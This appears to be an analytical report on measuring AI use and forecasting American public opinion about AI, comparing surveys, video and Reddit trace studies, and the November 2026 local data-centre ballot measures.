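In Brookings' *Counting AI*, Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson propose combining surveys with usage records in a "Generative AI Intensity Index". They write that surveys such as the BTOS are essential as benchmarks but don't measure how intensively a firm uses AI, and that each extra question adds to the burden on respondents. Providers already count the tokens each customer uses, so they could report activity without asking firms anything.

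Under the proposal, each provider would convert its counts into a common unit, the "normalized token equivalent", so that text from one model and images from another could be added together. Each provider would then total these by customers' industry and region, remove anything that identified customers, and send the totals to the statistical agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the rules for counting. Quarterly worker surveys would anchor the index, and the usage data would update it between surveys, much as the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model revises its estimate of economic growth when new data arrive.

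Surveys would set the level and traces would fill the gaps, an approach that worked for state polls and for estimating wealth in Rwanda. If all the large providers took part, it would also solve the problem that each one sees only its own users.

The common unit is the hardest part. A newer model may use five times as many tokens as an older one to answer the same question because it reasons at length first. Unless the agencies adjusted for that, the index would show a surge in AI use when a provider had only changed its model. They would have to revise the conversion with almost every release, and each revision could make earlier and later figures hard to compare, as the new wording did in the BTOS. The index would also miss firms that run freely available models on their own computers, since no provider meters that use.

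Goldschlag recommends that AI companies share records of their business customers with the statistical agencies, under the privacy rules that already protect survey answers. The agencies could then match each customer to its size, industry and survey response. They could count the firms that told the BTOS they did not use AI but were paying for it, and the firms that said they used AI but paid nothing and relied on free tools. These counts would show how much AI use the survey and the payment records each miss, and would let forecasters convert between the two measures without guessing, as they have to now.

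## Forecasting public opinion about AI

Americans are using AI more, but few are enthusiastic about it. In June 2026, 52 percent of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

Social media suggests almost the opposite of what surveys do. *Memes > Doom*, a newsletter study of about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, found roughly three videos embracing AI for every one resisting it. A forecaster who treated those videos as a poll would expect little public opposition to AI.

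Pew has asked its question six times, most recently of 3,488 members of its randomly recruited panel. The margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points.

| Year | More concerned (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited (%) | More concerned, under 30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 |
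| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 |

Pew changed the wording of its question once, after 2021. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. The new wording can't explain the rise in concern, because concern hardly changed between 2021 and 2022. It rose by 14 percentage points between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after ChatGPT's release, while the question stayed the same.

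### How the video study worked

The researchers searched for 2026 videos that matched keywords for positive or negative views of AI. The videos they found had more than 2 billion views in total. Speech-recognition software transcribed them, and two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, labelled the transcripts in several passes. The first pass judged whether a video was relevant and which side it took, the second checked those labels more strictly, and the last assigned a topic. The researchers set the cut-offs for these labels by checking samples by hand.

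The topics were weighted by views, so one video with a million views counts as much as a thousand videos with a thousand views each.

| Topic of videos embracing AI | Share (%) | Topic of videos resisting AI | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI memes and effects | 43 | Theft of creative work | 22 |
| Careers and productivity | 25 | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19 |
| Creative tools | 15 | Job losses | 13 |
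| Education | 8 | General dislike of AI | 13 |
| AI companions | 4 | Threats to human survival | 8 |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1 | Energy and data centres | 6 |

The keyword search could have produced much of the three-to-one ratio. If the keywords found 60 percent of the videos embracing AI but only 30 percent of those resisting it, a true ratio of 1.5 to 1 would appear as 3 to 1. The study doesn't list its keywords, so outsiders can't check for this. It also draws conclusions about Americans without describing any filter for country. Many meme videos contain little speech, so a model working from transcripts has little text to classify.

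### Why the videos and the surveys disagree

Age differences between these platforms' users and the public explain little of the gap. Even among adults under 30, the heaviest users of TikTok, Pew found that 55 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 11 percent were more excited than concerned, so no mix of age groups could produce a majority in favor of AI. Party differences also explain little. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) reports that about one in ten people in each party were more excited than concerned.

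People who make or watch AI videos are probably more likely than others to use AI, and users do have a better opinion of it. But they still lean negative. In a March 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 47 percent of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, and 16 percent expected them to be mostly or entirely positive. Among people who had never used AI, about 61 percent expected negative effects. A month earlier, YouGov (2026) had found that 63 percent of Americans had used AI. Together these figures imply that about

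(47 − 0.37 × 61) / 0.63 = 39 percent

of users expected negative effects. At most 16/0.63, or about 25 percent, expected positive ones, even if every optimist was a user. Video makers could still be unusual among users, since a small minority makes most TikTok videos and people who enjoy AI tools have more to show.

Recommendation systems may also favour AI content. One reader of the study argued in a comment that views aren't endorsements, because platforms promote AI videos whether or not people want them and some viewers watch to mock them. The ratio might then reflect which videos are profitable for creators to make. This is plausible, but the study can't test it. A first step would be to compare each side's share of videos with its share of views. If videos embracing AI were 60 percent of the total but had 75 percent of the views, either viewers or the platforms' software must have favoured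 them.

There is better evidence that the study counted use as approval. Another reader objected to classing AI-generated memes as positive, since making a funny panda video with AI shows nothing about what its maker thinks of the technology. If the topic shares also apply to the overall ratio, removing memes and effects reduces it from 3 to 1 to

3 × (1 − 0.43) = 1.7 to 1

and removing creative tools as well reduces it to about 1.3 to 1. *Memes > Doom* had already conceded much of this point. It calls the two sides "adopters" and "resisters" because sentiment is too crude a label, and warns that the ratio doesn't mean people feel positive about AI overall.

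The remaining explanation is that videos mostly show what AI does for one person, while surveys often ask about society. In October 2025, Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* asked 500 US adults whether they agreed with a statement from an Ipsos poll: "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks." Half agreed and 20 percent disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had been thinking about when they answered.

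| What respondents considered | Share of respondents (%) | Agreed (%) | Disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64 | 62 | 10 |
| At least some effects on society | 36 | 31 | 39 |

Second Raven's conclusion that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers is too strong, because nobody assigned respondents what to think about. People who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention society, especially since the interview came after they had answered.

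Pew Research Center made a fairer comparison in February 2026 by asking the same people how AI would affect society and how it would affect them (*Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative*, 2026). Forty percent expected a negative effect on society and 31 percent expected one on themselves, according to a Futurism summary reposted in *Polls* (2026). This nine-point difference is much smaller than Second Raven's. The personal focus of the videos therefore explains part of that larger gap, and counting use as approval probably explains more.

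*Memes > Doom* also calls social media a leading indicator, because people form views there that later appear in polls. But young adults, the group most exposed to such videos, have so far become more negative about AI faster than other age groups. The share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, while among people 65 and over it was 59 percent in both years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) similarly found that the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 to 47 percent over the same two years. The videos all date from 2026, so their effect may not have appeared in polls yet.

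### Trust on Reddit

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, using Reddit posts written between 30 November 2022 and 30 June 2025. Its dataset is the roughly 230,000 posts that contained a keyword about generative AI, out of 1.9 million from 39 communities about AI and related technology.

Five paid annotators read each of 2,690 posts and judged whether it expressed trust, distrust, both or neither. The researchers kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three annotators agreed and used some of them to test language models. The best model, GPT-5.1, then labelled the full collection. It found trust in 31 percent of posts, distrust in 26 percent, both in 1 percent and neither in 41 percent.

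The 5-point lead for trust is uncertain. Among the posts that people labelled by hand, more expressed distrust (979) than trust (812). Dropping the posts on which annotators disagreed may have distorted that sample, but if it was as representative as the paper describes, the order shouldn't have reversed.

The labels also measure something narrower than opinion about AI. In one post labelled as trust, a student said a ChatGPT cheat sheet made physics easier to learn. A post labelled as distrust complained that GPT-4 had become slow and kept failing. Someone can trust a chatbot to help with physics and still fear what AI will do to jobs, and a devoted user may complain most when the chatbot breaks.

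*What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, Drexel University's press release for the study, suggests that the public remains largely divided on how far to trust AI. The paper itself says more cautiously that its findings reflect particular online communities. In a February 2026 YouGov survey, 35 percent of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount and 58 percent trusted it little or not at all. Among those with a clear view, 38 percent trusted AI, compared with 54 percent on Reddit.

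A biased source can still show change, so the trend matters more to a forecaster than the level. In most months, about 30 to 35 percent of the Reddit posts expressed trust and 20 to 30 percent expressed distrust. Trust rose somewhat in mid-2023, after the release of new models, and distrust jumped late that year around an OpenAI developer event.

The largest change in Pew's series came in the same period but did not appear in the Reddit data. Between December 2022 and August 2023, public concern rose by 14 points while the share of Reddit posts expressing trust held steady or grew. Reddit and Pew agree better from 2023 to 2025, when both were nearly flat. But in Gallup's surveys, the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 to 31 percent over those two years, before rising to 39 percent in 2026. An analyst could therefore say that Reddit did or did not match the surveys, depending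 on which survey they chose. The Reddit data end before the 2026 change, so they can't show whether posts would have given any warning of it.

### How the question changes the answer

Surveys about AI also disagree with one another, mostly because they offer different answers.

| Survey | What it asked about | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | Middle answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | Excitement or concern about AI in daily life | 9 | 52 | 37 |
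| Gallup, May 2026 | More good or more harm | 9 | 39 | 52 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | More good or more harm | 34 | 55 | Not offered |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Effects on society | 16 | 47 | 27 |
| Ipsos, 2025 | Benefits and drawbacks of products and services that use AI | 42 | 41 | – |

Roser compared five surveys that used probability samples, including the first three in the table, and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. The ratio was almost six to one in Pew's survey but only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's, where people couldn't choose a middle answer. Many people who say they are "equally concerned and excited" evidently give a positive answer when they have to choose.

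Roser's title overstates the result by saying that it holds "no matter how you ask". The Ipsos question, which Roser's comparison didn't include, produced a tie, and Second Raven's version of it produced a large positive majority. Asking about "products and services" brings to mind things people have chosen to use, and people tend to agree with survey statements.

Small changes to the answer options also affect poll results. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), a January poll, 26 percent thought AI's effects on society would be "very" or "somewhat" positive. In a March poll, 16 percent chose "entirely" or "mostly" positive. Some people may have changed their minds, but "mostly positive" is a stronger claim than "somewhat positive", and the March poll also let people say that the effects would be equally good and bad. A forecaster who joined the two polls into a trend would see a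 large drop in optimism that may not have happened.

Respondents also differ in what they think "AI" means. Most of the people Second Raven interviewed were thinking of tools such as ChatGPT, but others had in mind fitness trackers, search engines, medical tools or something futuristic. In research for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), some participants defined AI as computation and others as a sentient, autonomous being. This makes trends in long series like Pew's harder to interpret. If respondents thought of voice assistants in 2021 and think of chatbots now, their answers can change even if their opinions of both technologies have not.

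### Concern, priorities and behaviour

The right evidence depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. General concern about AI is a poor guide to whether people will stop paying for it, and payment records are better evidence. According to *Polls*, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, while about half of the public remained more concerned than excited. A forecast of widespread cancellations based on Pew's 2024 result would probably have been wrong.

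People can also be concerned about an issue without considering it a priority. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when surveys asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, only about 0.6 percent mentioned technology, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* A candidate who campaigned on AI because of the first figure could find that few people based their vote on it.

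That 0.6 percent is one of the few survey results about AI that people had forecast. At the start of 2025, 421 forecasters estimated the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the most important problem. Their median forecast was 2 percent, which was 1.4 percentage points too high. The latest figure at the time was about 0.4 percent, so a forecast of no change would have been off by only about 0.2 points. The organisers had recruited forecasters mainly through X and a newsletter about AI, and three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that very advanced AI would turn out extremely badly. They may have expected the public to adopt their own priorities.

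A second case is weaker evidence. In the Manifold market *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?*, traders using play money gave a 33 percent chance that at least 13 percent of Americans would say AI does more good than harm. Gallup found that 9 percent did. The traders were right to think an improvement unlikely, but one result isn't enough to judge whether 33 percent was a good estimate.

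Manifold's market *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* will be settled by the last YouGov poll of 2026, using positive answers minus negative ones. The rules allow a question about either benefits and drawbacks or positive and negative effects. The first wording gave −11 in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and a version of the second gave −31 in March 2026. Traders therefore have to guess which question YouGov will ask as well as what people will think.

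### The data centre votes of November 2026

Opinion data about AI can be checked against behaviour in local votes on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on 3 November 2026. The side favouring restrictions on data centres won 46 of them, with 73 percent of about 260,000 votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where 430 people voted.

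Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 71 percent of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on building data centres in an October poll by Bowling Green State University. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and restriction won every one, as the poll had suggested. This was an easy test, though, because most of the votes were lopsided. The poll also covered the whole state, while the votes took place where opposition had already organised. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, notes that citizens rather than officials started more than half of all the measures.

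The video study would have been a poor guide to how data centres fared. A forecaster who took its three-to-one ratio as a measure of public support would have expected them to do well. Its topics would also have been misleading, because energy and data centres made up 6 percent of video views on the resisting side, or about 1.5 percent of all views if the ratio also holds for views. People may seldom watch videos about data centres and still vote against one near their homes.

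The votes also measure opinion about AI imperfectly. Lundry argues that people were voting on their electricity bills rather than the technology. Support for restriction averaged 76 percent where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64 percent where it didn't, so wording may have mattered here too, although the towns differed in other ways. For forecasting local votes, a poll that quoted the actual measure would be more useful than any general question about AI.

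### Two tests for 2027

The first test would use Pew's question about whether people are more concerned than excited about AI, which Pew is likely to ask again in summer 2027. The baseline forecast is that the share who are more concerned will stay at 52 percent. Across the five intervals between past surveys, forecasting no change would have missed by 1, 14, 1, 1 and 2 points, an average of 3.8. Four of those changes were small enough to be sampling error, so trace data could have improved on the baseline only by predicting the 14-point jump in 2023.

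By 31 May 2027, a forecaster could repeat the video study with the same keywords and labelling model, compare January to May 2027 with the same months of 2026, and publish a forecast of Pew's figure. There is no past data for converting a change in the video ratio into points of concern, so the first forecast would predict little more than the direction of change. If videos lead opinion, a rise in the ratio should come before a fall in concern. YouGov asks about AI more often than Pew, so repeating one of its questions with fixed wording would supply more results than Pew's single annual figure.

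Local votes would provide many results at once. Suppose 40 data centre measures are on ballots on 2 November 2027. A week earlier, the forecaster would publish an estimate of the restricting side's share of the vote in each place, using local polls, posts or petition signature counts. The baseline would be the 2026 average for the same type of measure, such as the 79 percent that Lundry found for votes on a specific project. A method no better than the baseline would be closer to the result in 27 or more of the 40 places only about 2 percent of the time, if the measures were independent. Neighbouring towns often vote alike, so the forecaster should also report the comparison for each state.
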